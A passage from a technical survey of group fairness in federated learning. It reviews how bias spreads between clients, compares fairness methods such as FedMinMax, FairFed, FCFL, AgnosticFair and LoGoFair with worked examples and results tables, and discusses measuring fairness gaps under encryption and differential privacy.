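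Differences between clients' data may explain why income came out worse than the other census tasks, since the states' income data differed more. *Questionable Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) also gives such differences as the reason federated models are vulnerable to unfairness. But the photograph clients held random samples of the same collection, so the gap can widen without such differences.

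The measured race gaps are probably larger than the true ones. Each is the largest difference between any two of nine racial groups. With 2,000 test subjects per state, some groups have so few members that a handful of errors can produce a large difference.

Four of the five other federated algorithms gave similar results on income, with sex gaps of 0.199 to 0.203 and accuracy close to FedAvg's. The fifth, Scaffold, had a gap of only 0.099, but its accuracy of 69.5% was below that of clients training alone.

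### Who gains and who loses

When the models predicted income and sex was the protected attribute, nearly every client gained accuracy by joining the federation, but most ended up with a wider gap between the sexes than if they had trained alone. Joining tended to narrow the gap for clients that had the largest gaps when training alone and widen it for those that had the smallest. A client that had carefully collected balanced data could therefore end up with a less fair model by joining.

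Part of this pattern follows arithmetically from how Chang and Shokri define a client's benefit, which is its gap when training alone minus its gap with the federated model. If the federated model had a gap of 0.2 on every client, a client with a gap of 0.3 when training alone would gain 0.1 and a client with a gap of 0.1 would lose 0.1, regardless of what caused the 0.2 gap.

A second analysis bears more directly on whether bias spreads. In each round, Chang and Shokri recomputed the average without client $i$'s update and checked how the gap at client $j$ changed. Adding these changes up over all rounds gives client $i$'s influence on client $j$:

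$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Delta(w_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(w_t, D_j)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the fairness gap, $D_j$ is client $j$'s data and $w_{t,-i}$ is the average without client $i$. A positive number means that client $i$ narrowed the gap at client $j$. Clients with large gaps of their own generally widened other clients' gaps, and their harmful influence kept growing throughout training. Clients with small gaps did the opposite. This measures the effect of leaving a client out of one average at a time, which may differ from the effect of training without it from the start.

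When the least biased client trained the shared model on its own data, the gap narrowed, and averaging with the other clients widened it again. These effects were reversed at the most biased client.

### The 6% of parameters that carry the bias

The income model relied heavily on sex, one of its inputs. Chang and Shokri therefore examined the first-layer weights that act directly on sex, which make up 104 of the model's 1,792 parameters, or about 6%. Local training at the most biased client made these weights larger relative to the rest of the layer, and averaging passed the increase on to every client. Training at the least biased client made them smaller.

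They then multiplied these weights by a constant in the finished federated model, leaving everything else alone:

| Weights on sex | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.198 | 0.217 | 78.5% |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 77.9% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 67% |

Shrinking 6% of the parameters reduced the equalized odds gap by about three quarters and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Scaling other first-layer weights had little effect on the gap.

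This result is striking but narrow. Any model that takes sex as an input has weights that act on it, so the experiment shows where the bias is in this model but doesn't show that federated training always stores bias in a few places. Chang and Shokri note that developers may not be allowed to use sex as an input, and that a model can then discriminate through related information, such as a postcode that stands in for race. In that case there may be no small set of weights to shrink.

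### What later work confirmed or limited

*Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) likewise describes bias spreading from one client to others whose data are not biased, and shows a client's local gap changing when the server averages the models. Chang and Shokri reported similar results in an appendix, using skin-lesion images from four medical centres. At all four, FedAvg was less accurate than training alone and had a larger difference in accuracy between the sexes, though the results varied a lot between runs.

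Bendoukha, Arcolezi and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, found that averaging can also produce a fairer model, because unfair updates with opposite biases can offset one another. If one client's training raises the weight on sex and another's lowers it by the same amount, the averaged weight does not change. Whether joining a federation helps or harms a client therefore depends on whether the other clients' biases are mostly in the same direction, which may be the case for income by sex across US states.

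Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, moved closer to realistic conditions by removing sex, marital status and race from the inputs and allowing up to 20,000 training examples per client. Ten states had data biased by sex and ten had data biased by marital status, partly because the researchers removed records to create or strengthen the bias. In such a federation, a method that targets only one attribute may not help half the clients. In a simpler case, Chang and Shokri found that reweighting the income data by sex cut the sex gap from 0.198 to about 0.045 but left the race gap at about 0.52.

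*Friends in Unexpected Places* (2024) reports that personalised models can narrow local gaps even without any step aimed at fairness.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial federations. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed tested fairness methods on data from the field in question. Splitting census records by state is better than splitting them randomly, but no group of states has trained such a model together.

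### Which gap matters to the people affected

A woman who applies for a loan deals with one bank. If that bank approves men more readily than women like her, it doesn't help her that another bank does the reverse. Local fairness therefore matters, because a global gap of zero can hide discrimination at individual banks. *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci et al., 2025) calls such a result an "illusion of fairness" and describes two ways it arises. Clients may be biased against different groups, such as Black people at one and Asian people at another, or on different attributes, such as race at one and sex at another.

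An average of the local gaps can hide a badly treated minority. If 19 hospitals have a gap of 0.01 and one has a gap of 0.50, the average is about 0.03. A developer should look at the client with the largest gap as well as the average.

The global gap matters most when people have little choice of client. In the first lending case, women are approved less often because most of them use the bank where the model approves few people. If applicants at the two banks are equally likely to repay, the model penalises people for where they bank, which mainly harms women, and the local gaps would not show this. But if client 2's applicants are half as likely to repay, the lower approval rate reflects a real difference in risk, and closing the gap would require wrong decisions. The overall approval rates are the same in both situations, so the developer also needs to know the repayment rates, which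 may themselves reflect past discrimination.

Duan and colleagues argue that both gaps matter in a network of hospitals, because the network must be fair to everyone it serves and each hospital must be fair to its own patients. They describe fairness across the network as a legal requirement, but they cite a bill that Congress did not pass.

On phones, the local gap is often undefined because a phone with one owner holds data on only one sex. Small institutions may have data on both sexes but too little to estimate the gap precisely. At a bank with 80 male and 20 female applicants and an approval rate of about 50%, the standard error of the local gap is 12.5 points. A measured gap of 20 points could easily be due to chance, and so could a measured gap of zero when a real gap exists.

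A gap also does not show whether anyone is better or worse off. The wider income gap in Chang and Shokri's experiment could mean that the model became worse at recognising high-earning women, or that it improved for both sexes but more for men. A client deciding whether to join a federation should compare the federated model's error rates for each group with those of its own model. If they had considered only accuracy, nearly all 51 clients would have joined, including most of those whose gap then widened. Corbucci and colleagues point out that the organisation makes this decision, while the people in its data bear the consequences.

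## Training methods for fairness across protected groups

A developer who wants to narrow a gap between protected groups can change how much each person's data or each client's update counts in training. The developer can also change the training objective to limit the gap, or adjust the model's decisions after training without changing the model. These approaches need different information from clients and differ in how they handle a client whose data all come from one group, such as a hospital in a neighbourhood where nearly everyone has the same ethnic background.

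### Raising the weight of the worst-off group

AFL raises the weight of clients with high losses. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, do the same for groups of people. Let $L_a(w)$ be the average loss of model $w$ on everyone in group $a$, whichever client holds their data. Their method, FedMinMax, looks for

$$\min_w \; \max_{\mu} \; \sum_a \mu_a L_a(w),$$

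where the group weights $\mu_a$ are non-negative and sum to one. In general this gives a different model from AFL, because one client's loss can mix several groups. Training starts with each $\mu_a$ equal to the group's share of the data, $n_a/n$, and one round goes like this:

1. The server computes $\alpha_a = \mu_a \div (n_a/n)$, which is how much one example from group $a$ should count. It sends these numbers to every client along with the model.
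2. Each client takes a single gradient step on all its data, multiplying each example's loss by the $\alpha$ of that person's group.
3. The client returns its new model and the old model's average loss on each group it holds.
4. The server averages the models by number of examples. It also combines the reported losses into one loss per group, counting each client by how many members of the group it has.
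5. The server adds a multiple of each group's loss to that group's weight and projects the weights back onto the simplex, as in AFL.

At the end the server returns the average of the models from all rounds.

Suppose group a has 800 of 1,000 examples and a loss of 0.2, while group b has 200 and a loss of 0.7. The groups' starting weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so every example counts as 1. With a step size of 0.5, the weights rise to 0.9 and 0.55, and the projection brings them down to 0.675 and 0.325. In the next round, an example from group a counts as 0.84 and one from group b counts as 1.63, almost twice as much.

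Papadaki and colleagues prove that this produces exactly the model that one would get by pooling the data and running the same procedure in one place. Let client $k$ have $n_{a,k}$ examples from group $a$, with average loss $L_{a,k}$. Averaging the clients' weighted losses by size gives

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \sum_a \frac{n_{a,k}}{n_k}\, \alpha_a L_{a,k}(w) \;=\; \sum_a \mu_a L_a(w),$$

because $n_k$ cancels and the remaining counts add up to each group's overall average. All clients start from the same model and take one step, so averaging their models is the same as taking one step along the averaged gradient. The match needs every client in every round and only one step per round. If clients took ten steps, they would drift towards their own optima, as in ordinary federated averaging.

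They also assume that a group's data follow the same distribution at every client. The fairness claim depends on this assumption, although the equation above holds without it. If women at one hospital differ from women at another, the model can have a low average loss for women overall and still perform badly for women at one of the hospitals.

Like the original AFL algorithm, FedMinMax needs a round of communication for every step, so it is practical mainly for a modest number of institutions that are always online.

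A client without members of a group causes no difficulty. Its $n_{a,k}$ is zero, it reports nothing for that group, and the server relies on the clients that do have members. In one test on the Adult census records, 20 clients held only men and 20 held only women. The table gives the cross-entropy loss for four groups:

| Group | FedAvg | FedMinMax | Minimax on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men earning up to $50,000 | 0.263 | 0.411 | 0.412 |
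| Men earning more | 0.700 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| Women earning up to $50,000 | 0.069 | 0.417 | 0.416 |
| Women earning more | 1.226 | 0.346 | 0.347 |

The results still matched those of pooled training, and the largest loss fell from 1.226 to 0.452. But the loss for women on lower incomes, who are about 29% of the people in the records, rose sixfold. The average loss, weighted by each group's share of the data, rose from about 0.33 to 0.42.

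These groups combine sex with income, which is what the model predicts. An ordinary model does badly on high earners because there are few of them, so a method that rebalances high and low earners would improve the worst group even if it ignored sex. A test on US employment data suggests that this kind of rebalancing explains much of the gain. FedMinMax cut the largest loss from 0.486 to 0.383 when the groups combined race with employment status, but only from 0.556 to 0.545 when the groups were nine racial categories alone and the model was simpler.

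A developer could also give every group a separate weight at every client, so that women at one hospital and women at another count as different groups. Papadaki and colleagues compared this variant with FedMinMax on small photographs (CIFAR-10), using the ten kinds of object as the "groups". The table gives the worst group's loss, measured by the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities:

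| Division of the data | One weight per group | One weight per group and client |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clients, all with every group | 0.352 | 0.358 |
| 40 clients, all with every group | 0.351 | 0.381 |
| 40 clients, each with half the groups | 0.351 | 0.378 |
| 40 clients, each with one group | 0.351 | 0.352 |

With 40 clients that all hold every group, the variant has 400 weights instead of 10, and each depends on at most 125 photographs. A weight can then rise because a client's few examples happen to be hard. The variant's disadvantage nearly disappears when each client has a single group, since each weight then depends on ten times as much data. FedMinMax's weights are more reliable, but it cannot target a group on which the model performs poorly at only one client.

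### Giving more weight to clients whose gaps are typical

*FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) changes how much each client's model counts in the average. Clients can use any method to reduce bias in their own training. For example, a client can reweight its examples so that sex and income are unrelated in the weighted data. If 10% of its examples are high-earning women, but multiplying the shares of women and of high earners gives 15%, each of those examples counts 1.5 times.

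FairFed tracks the equal opportunity gap, which is the true positive rate of the disadvantaged group minus that of the other group, so a negative number means that the disadvantaged group does worse. Each round has these steps:

1. Each client trains the model with its own method of reducing bias.
2. Each client measures the current shared model on its own data. It takes its number of correctly approved women and divides by the number of qualified women in the whole federation, does the same for men, and subtracts. The sum of these differences over all clients is the global gap, $F$.
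3. The server sends back $F$ and the overall accuracy. Client $k$ computes its distance from the global gap, $\Delta_k = |F - F_k|$, where $F_k$ is its local gap.
4. The client's weight changes by $-\beta(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average distance and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment.
5. The server averages the clients' models with the new weights.

Secure aggregation can carry out the sums, so the server need not see any one client's figures.

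Suppose the global gap is −0.10 and $\beta$ is 1:

| Client | Old weight | Local gap | Distance from −0.10 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.16 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | +0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The average distance is 0.06, so client 1's weight rises by 0.06 and client 3's falls by 0.06, even though the model is nearly fair on client 3. The rule gives more weight to clients whose gap is close to the global gap, rather than close to zero. When a client with a typical gap corrects its own bias, this is meant to reduce the shared model's bias across the whole federation, so the method works only as well as the clients' own corrections. The weight changes also accumulate. If client 3 stayed this far from the others, its weight would be negative after four rounds. The formula has no lower limit, so a developer would need to add one.

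A client with only one group has no local gap, so FairFed uses the difference between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy in place of $\Delta_k$. This keeps the client in the average, but its accuracy gives little information about how the model treats two groups. Local reweighting has no effect on such a client because every example gets a weight of one.

Ezzeldin and colleagues tested FairFed on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which the task is to predict reoffending and the attribute is race. They divided the people very unevenly, so that some clients had mostly one group. The gaps are in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs:

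| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.5% | −17.4 | 67.4% | −6.5 |
| Best local correction, plain averaging | 83.1% | +5.2 | 66.6% | −5.5 |
| Reweighting from the whole federation's counts | 83.4% | −3.0 | 67.3% | −6.0 |
| FedFB (server adjusts group weights each round) | 82.5% | −1.9 | 67.4% | −6.2 |
| FairFed with local reweighting | 83.0% | −1.7 | 67.2% | −5.7 |
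| FairFed with FairRep (local) | 82.4% | +2.3 | 66.1% | +3.7 |

On Adult, FairFed removed 90% of the gap and lost half a point of accuracy. On COMPAS, its best version removed 43% and lost 1.3 points. The paper's text gives reductions of 93% and 50%, which do not match its table. FairFed did only slightly better than the simpler methods, though. Reweighting with counts from the whole federation requires clients to report their counts only once, and on Adult it left a gap of 3.0 points with almost no loss of accuracy. When the clients' mixes of people were less extreme, the best local correction on Adult sometimes left a smaller gap than FairFed with local reweighting.

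Closing the equal opportunity gap left most of the demographic parity gap in place. On Adult, the demographic parity gap was 17.6 points under FedAvg and 11.6 points under FairFed with local reweighting.

The gains were smaller on data with natural divisions. In an income task with 51 clients (the US states and Puerto Rico), the gap between white and non-white people narrowed from −6.2 points to −5.0, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Local reweighting with plain averaging widened the gap slightly, to −6.6.

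In another test, the clients were three groups of hospital nurses, and the model predicted from wearable sensors whether a nurse was more stressed than usual. The gap between the sexes went from −19.9 points to +0.4, the paper's most striking result, while accuracy fell from 56.7% to 55.6%. Always predicting "not stressed" would be about 53% accurate on this data. A model that barely beats that baseline can easily treat two groups alike, so this is weak evidence.

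### Setting a limit for every client

Instead of changing weights, Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, set a limit on the gap at each client. Their method, FCFL, starts with

$$\min_w \; \max_k F_k(w) \quad \text{with} \quad g_k(w) \le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every client } k,$$

where $g_k$ is client $k$'s local gap and $\epsilon_k$ is its "fairness budget", the largest gap it will tolerate. This is AFL with an added limit on discrimination at each client. Since AFL's objective cannot choose between models with the same worst-case loss, FCFL adds another stage. Starting from the model $w^1$ that the objective above produces, it lowers the average loss while keeping every client's loss at or below $F_k(w^1)$ and every gap within its budget.

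In each round, every client sends the server the gradients of its loss and its gap. If some gap exceeds its budget, the server looks for a direction that lowers the largest excess without raising the largest loss. Otherwise, the server lowers the largest loss.

Two approximations make this workable. To avoid the jumps in AFL's gradient, FCFL replaces the largest loss with

$$\delta \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{F_k/\delta},$$

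which is close to TERM's formula. It is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most $\delta \ln K$. For 11 hospitals and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 0.024, and $\delta$ shrinks as training goes on. FCFL treats the largest excess over a budget in the same way.

FCFL also approximates the gap, which has no useful gradient because it is calculated from yes-or-no decisions. FCFL replaces each decision with a steep function of the predicted probability, which turns 0.4 into 0.02 and 0.6 into 0.98.

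A model that approves everyone has no demographic parity gap at any client, so some model always meets the budgets, but there may be no useful model that does. Cui and colleagues tested this with intensive-care records from 11 hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would stay for more than a week, and the protected attribute was race.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst hospital's accuracy | Largest gap |
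|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with a penalty on the gaps | 67.6% | 59.3% | 11.0 points |
| AgnosticFair | 69.5% | 60.1% | 11.5 points |
| FCFL, budget of 10 points | 69.1% | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
| FCFL, budget of 5 points | 69.1% | 60.9% | 6.8 points |

FCFL had the smallest gaps, and its accuracy at the worst hospital was at least as high as the other methods'. But with the tighter budget, its largest gap was 6.8 points, over the limit of 5. (The main text gives 0.68, probably a misprint.) It may have exceeded the limit because a gap that meets the budget on a hospital's training data can be wider on other patients, especially where one group is small.

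Clients can have different budgets. In another test, each client's budget was a fraction of its gap without any limit. Cutting this fraction to 20% reduced the largest gap among the hospitals from about 20 points to 5, while the worst hospital's accuracy fell from about 62% to 60%. Cui and colleagues suggest that banks and hospitals should all have the same budget, and that in less sensitive uses, such as advertising, clients could try several combinations and vote.

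FCFL limits the gap between groups only within each client, so it does not control the global gap. A client with one group has no gap to limit. Its loss still counts in the objective, but nothing in the objective prevents the model from treating its patients worse than the other group's patients at other hospitals. If every hospital served a single group, FCFL would be AFL with the extra stage.

### Staying fair when the population changes

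A limit on the gap may hold for the training data and fail for the people who later use the model. Du, Xu and colleagues address this in *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning* (2020). As in AFL, an adversary reweights the data to make the loss as large as possible. In their method, AgnosticFair, it does not reweight whole clients. It can raise the weight of any set of similar people, wherever they are. The weight of a person with features $x$ is

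$$\theta(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{200} c_m\, e^{-\lVert x - b_m\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The $b_m$ are 200 points from the training data, and raising $c_m$ gives more weight to everyone whose features are close to $b_m$. The training objective is

$$\min_w \max_{c} \; \frac1n \sum_i \theta(x_i)\,\ell_i(w) \quad \text{with} \quad \Big|\frac1n \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\,\theta(x_i)\, d_w(x_i)\Big| \le \tau,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on person $i$ and the weights average to one. In the limit, $s_i$ is 1 for the majority group and 0 for the minority, $\bar s$ is the average of $s_i$, and $d_w(x_i)$ is how far the person lies on the favourable side of the model's decision boundary. The sum is a covariance, which is positive if members of the majority tend to lie further on the favourable side. It stands in for the demographic parity gap, which is harder to optimise.

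The work is split as follows:

- Each client trains the model on its weighted data, with a penalty that depends on the covariance over the whole federation. It sends back its model and, for each of the 200 points, totals that describe how the loss, the weights and the covariance depend on $c_m$.
- With the model fixed, all these quantities are linear in the $c_m$. The server adds up the totals, solves a linear programme for the most damaging weights, and averages the models.

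AgnosticFair handles clients with data from only one group more naturally than FCFL does. Its covariance compares each person with the average for the whole federation, so a client with only women still contributes to the totals.

Du and colleagues tested their method on Adult and on a Dutch census, predicting who has a high income. They used two clients and treated sex as the protected attribute. They deliberately made the test population differ from the training population. On Adult, for example, most of the training records came from employees of private companies, while most of the test records came from other people.

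| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | Dutch accuracy | Dutch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 80.0% | 14.8 points | 79.5% | 19.5 points |
| AFL | 77.7% | 11.5 | 77.4% | 12.4 |
| Plain averaging with a limit on the gap | 75.3% | 8.5 | 70.1% | 9.6 |
| AgnosticFair without its limit on the gap | 82.9% | 13.1 | 81.6% | 21.5 |
| AgnosticFair | 76.3% | 2.0 | 72.1% | 3.7 |

An ordinary limit on the gap worked in training but largely failed on the new population, where the reweighted limit still worked. On Adult, the gaps at the two clients were also small, at 2.1 and 1.8 points. But accuracy fell substantially, by 3.7 points on Adult and 7.5 points on the Dutch data.

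When training and test records came from the same population, the reweighting made little difference. On Adult, AgnosticFair had 77.5% accuracy and a gap of 3.0 points, compared with 77.2% and 2.4 points for an ordinary limit on the gap. About 75% of people in Adult earn up to $50,000, so a model that put everyone in that category would be about 75% accurate with no gap. Plain averaging was 81.3% accurate on the same test, so both limits lost more than half of its improvement over that trivial model.

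The AgnosticFair paper describes its result as a guarantee of fairness on any local data. This is too strong, because the covariance limit applies only to the server's final set of weights, not to every set it could have chosen. When Cui and colleagues ran AgnosticFair on their 11 hospitals, the largest gap was 11.5 points, no better than with a simple penalty.

### Adjusting decisions after training

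Retraining a federated model can take a lot of resources, and some clients may have left by the time anyone notices a gap between groups. The developer can instead keep the model and change only the cutoff at which its score counts as a yes. For example, if the model approves anyone with a score of at least 0.5 and this favours men, the developer can require 0.55 from men and 0.45 from women.

A client can set a separate score cutoff for each group without sending anything, but this closes only the gap between groups in its own data. To close the global gap, clients have to share how scores are distributed in each group or adjust a common set of cutoffs together. Duan and colleagues used adjustments of this kind, which also require knowing each person's sex or race when the decision is made.

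*LoGoFair* derives the most accurate rule that meets limits on both kinds of gap at once. For demographic parity, with men coded as $s = 1$ and women as $s = -1$, its theorem reduces to a cutoff for each group at each client:

$$\text{cutoff} = \frac12 + \frac{s\,G}{2P(s)} + \frac{s\,H_k}{2P(s,k)}.$$

Here $P(s)$ is the group's share of all people in the federation, and $P(s,k)$ is the share who are in the group and at client $k$. The clients together adjust a number $G$ that controls the global gap, and each client $k$ fits its own number $H_k$ that controls the gap at that client.

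Suppose a bank has 80 male and 20 female applicants, in a federation with 100 applicants of each sex. If $G = 0.05$, the cutoff rises to 0.55 for men and falls to 0.45 for women at every bank. If this bank also needs $H_k = 0.02$, its cutoffs move by a further 0.025 for men and 0.10 for women, to 0.575 and 0.35. This local adjustment is four times as large for women because closing the gap that way changes fewer decisions. Changing the approval rate by 10 points takes two decisions among 20 women and eight among 80 men.

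A client with only one group has no local gap, so $H_k$ drops out and the client uses the shared cutoff for that group. The limit on the global gap still covers the people at such a client, which is an advantage over FCFL.

The cutoff rule is the most accurate one only if the scores are correct probabilities. If the model's scores are too low for women at one hospital, the cutoffs there will be wrong too. Moving a cutoff also cannot help if the model is bad at telling qualified women from unqualified ones, because lowering it to approve more women will also approve more unqualified ones. Unlike moving a cutoff, FedMinMax can change what the model learns about a group.

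On three real datasets, *LoGoFair* reports smaller gaps at both levels than earlier methods, with competitive accuracy. As clients' data became less alike, methods that target only one level got much worse at closing gaps at the other, as happened with FCFL at the global level and FedFB at the local level. Like *LoGoFair*, *FedFACT* starts from the most accurate rule under both limits. It extends the approach to tasks with more than two possible answers, and developers can apply it during training as well as afterwards.

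### Equal groups or a better-off worst group

Most of these methods are designed to make groups equal, while FedMinMax is designed to help the worst-off group. These goals can lead to very different models. Papadaki and colleagues include an artificial dataset simple enough to work out by hand. It has two equally large groups, and the model's only input is whether a feature $x$ is low or high. In group 0, the right answer is "yes" for 30% of people with a low $x$ and 60% of those with a high $x$. In group 1, the figures are 10% and 90%. The model assigns one probability to low $x$ and one to high $x$, and the loss is again the Brier score.

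| Aim | Prediction, low $x$ | Prediction, high $x$ | Group 0's loss | Group 1's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.483 | 0.213 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.310 |
| Equal losses, as low as possible | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.488 | 0.488 |

Making the losses equal gives both groups higher losses than the ordinary model does. Group 0's answers are harder to predict, so its loss cannot go below 0.45, and the losses can be made equal only by making group 1's predictions worse. The losses measured in Papadaki and colleagues' experiment are close to the first two rows. For groups 0 and 1 respectively, FedAvg's losses were 0.487 and 0.214 when every client had both groups, and FedMinMax's were 0.451 and 0.310.

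They argue that minimax training avoids unnecessary harm, and they keep every group's weight slightly above zero so that the model never ignores a group completely. But in the example, group 0 gains 0.033 and group 1 loses 0.097. This harm is necessary only if one assumes that any gain for the worst-off group, however small, outweighs any loss for the other. A developer who wants to help the worst-off group without hurting the other would have to keep the ordinary model here, because any change that helps group 0 hurts group 1. If the model could use group membership as an input, the conflict would disappear, and the losses could be 0.45 and 0.18.

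*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) lists an intermediate method based on bounded group loss, which minimises the average loss while keeping each group's loss below a ceiling. In this example, a ceiling of 0.47 would give group 0 a loss of 0.470 and group 1 a loss of about 0.228. The developer has to justify the ceiling, but at least the choice is explicit.

Equalising is easier to defend when the groups compete for the same thing. If a bank can make only 100 loans, or an employer can interview only 20 people, a higher approval rate for men means fewer places for women, and the gap measures how the places are shared. Every group can have a low loss while the places are shared unequally, as in the earlier example, where even a lender with perfect foresight approved twice as many people in one group as in the other. In diagnosis, a correct result for one patient takes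 nothing from another, so making the model less accurate for men would not help any woman.

The main results for FairFed, FCFL and AgnosticFair give the gap between groups and the overall accuracy, but not the rate for each group. They therefore do not show whether a gap closed because the model found more of the qualified women or because it missed more of the qualified men.

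## Working with protected attributes the server may not see

Nearly every group fairness method requires someone to know who belongs to which group. FairFed needs the number of qualified women each client approved, and FedMinMax needs each group's loss. Yet clients often join a federation because they are not allowed to share such personal information.

Keeping records with the clients does not fully hide them. *Fairness and Privacy-Preserving in Federated Learning* (Rafi, Noor and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that use only the model updates. An attacker can train a classifier to tell from an update whether the client's data have a particular property. An attacker can also adjust made-up examples until they would produce the same update, at which point they resemble the real ones. Secure aggregation makes both attacks harder, because the server sees only the sum of the updates.

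### Computing the gap from totals

The server can measure the global gap without seeing any client's figures. Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees*, do it with a protocol called CryptoFair-FL:

1. Each client runs the model on its own data and fills in four counts, the numbers of approvals and refusals in each of two groups.
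2. It encrypts the counts with a scheme that lets anyone add encrypted numbers without reading them.
3. The server adds up the encrypted counts from all clients.
4. A minimum number of clients together decrypt the four totals. No single client, and not the server, can decrypt anything alone.
5. The server divides approvals by group size and subtracts one rate from the other.

For the two banks that treated men and women alike but had different approval rates, the counts are:

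| | Men approved | Men refused | Women approved | Women refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Client 2 | 6 | 14 | 24 | 56 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 36 | 64 |

The server sees only the last row, which is enough to calculate the 18-point gap. Measuring equalized odds requires eight counts, because each client must also separate people by their true outcome.

Totals can still reveal private information. With only two banks, either one can subtract its own counts from the total to get the other's. If a client leaves between two measurements and nothing else changes, the difference between the totals is that client's counts. If a group has only one member in the whole federation, the total shows the decision about that person.

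### Why the same noise hurts a small group more

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn by such subtraction. With a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$, added noise keeps any published result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times more likely with a given person's record than without it. Ali and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a factor of about 1.65.

Each person adds one to exactly one of the four counts, so Laplace noise with scale $1/\varepsilon = 2$ is enough. Its standard deviation is 2.8 people. In CryptoFair-FL, however, every client adds noise to its own counts before encrypting them, so with ten clients the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 9.

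Suppose the model approves exactly half of a group of 50 and half of a group of 5,000, and the noise adds 9 to the approvals and takes 9 off the refusals:

| | Group of 50 | Group of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True approvals and refusals | 25 and 25 | 2,500 and 2,500 |
| After the noise | 34 and 16 | 2,509 and 2,491 |
| Measured approval rate | 68% | 50.2% |
| Typical error from the noise | 12.6 points | 0.13 points |
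| Typical error from chance in who applied | 7.1 points | 0.7 points |

The model treats the two groups identically, but the server measures a gap of almost 18 points. For a rate near one half, the typical error from noise is $\sigma / (\sqrt{2}\, n_a)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each total and $n_a$ is the size of the group. A group 100 times larger has 100 times less error from noise, but only ten times less sampling error. Noise is therefore the main source of error in the small group and hardly matters in the large one. Noise also tends to create gaps where none exist, since a gap cannot be negative. Here, a model with no true gap would show a measured gap of about 10 points on average.

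Ali and colleagues propose a lower limit on the privacy budget, $\varepsilon \ge 2/(\tau\, n_{\min})$, for measuring the gap to within $\tau$ when the smaller group has $n_{\min}$ members. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\tau$ set to 5 percentage points, the smaller group needs at least 80 people. This is a rule of thumb at best, because the proof covers only tolerances finer than one person's effect on the rate. When ten clients each add noise, it takes about 130 people to reduce the typical error to 5 percentage points. The paper's accuracy guarantee omits the number of clients, although the variance in its derivation grows with that number.

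Each client could instead add noise with a tenth of the variance, so that only the total has the full variance. The typical error for the group of 50 would then fall from 12.6 points to 4, but each client's protection would depend on the others adding their share.

Measuring the gap repeatedly uses much more of the privacy budget. A hundred measurements at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ add up to 50, which gives practically no privacy guarantee. To keep the total at 0.5, each measurement would need about 50 times as much noise, even under the more favourable accounting that Ali and colleagues use. Methods such as FairFed, which measure the gap in every round, are therefore hard to combine with strong privacy when a group is small. In that case, a developer may do better to measure the gap once, on the finished model.

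Publishing exact gaps is risky, though. In Ali and colleagues' tests, an attacker using the fairness figures guessed protected attributes correctly 81% of the time. With the protocol's defences, the attacker was right 49% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin.

### What private training costs the minority

Noise added to the counts only makes the measurement less precise, but noise added during training changes the model. In the usual method, the server or the clients clip each update to a maximum length, average the updates and add noise in proportion to that maximum.

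Suppose 100 clients train a model with one parameter. The model already works well for 90 of them, whose updates are −0.1 each, but badly for the other ten, whose updates are +2 each. The plain average is +0.11, so the model moves in the direction the ten clients need. Clipping updates to a maximum size of 0.5 leaves the 90 small updates unchanged but shrinks the other ten to +0.5. The average becomes −0.04, and the model moves in the opposite direction.

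The noise adds to the problem. If the noise added to the sum has a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit, the average carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, which is also the most that any one client can contribute to it. This is intended, since the model should look nearly the same with or without any one client, but it also means that the model can't reliably learn a pattern that only one or two clients hold.

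In their 2019 paper *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that training neural networks with differential privacy reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. For example, a model that classified faces by gender was less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and differential privacy widened the gap. A federation that adds differential privacy to its training should therefore measure each group's accuracy again.

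### When the clients do not know the groups

A phone rarely holds a record of its owner's race, and a bank may never have asked its customers for theirs. The developer can then use a proxy, which is a guess at group membership based on, for example, a postcode or surname.

Random mistakes in a proxy make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have approval rates of 60% and 40%, and the proxy correctly classifies 80% of people in each. The people it assigns to the first group have an approval rate of $0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 56\%$, and the others have a rate of 44%. The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

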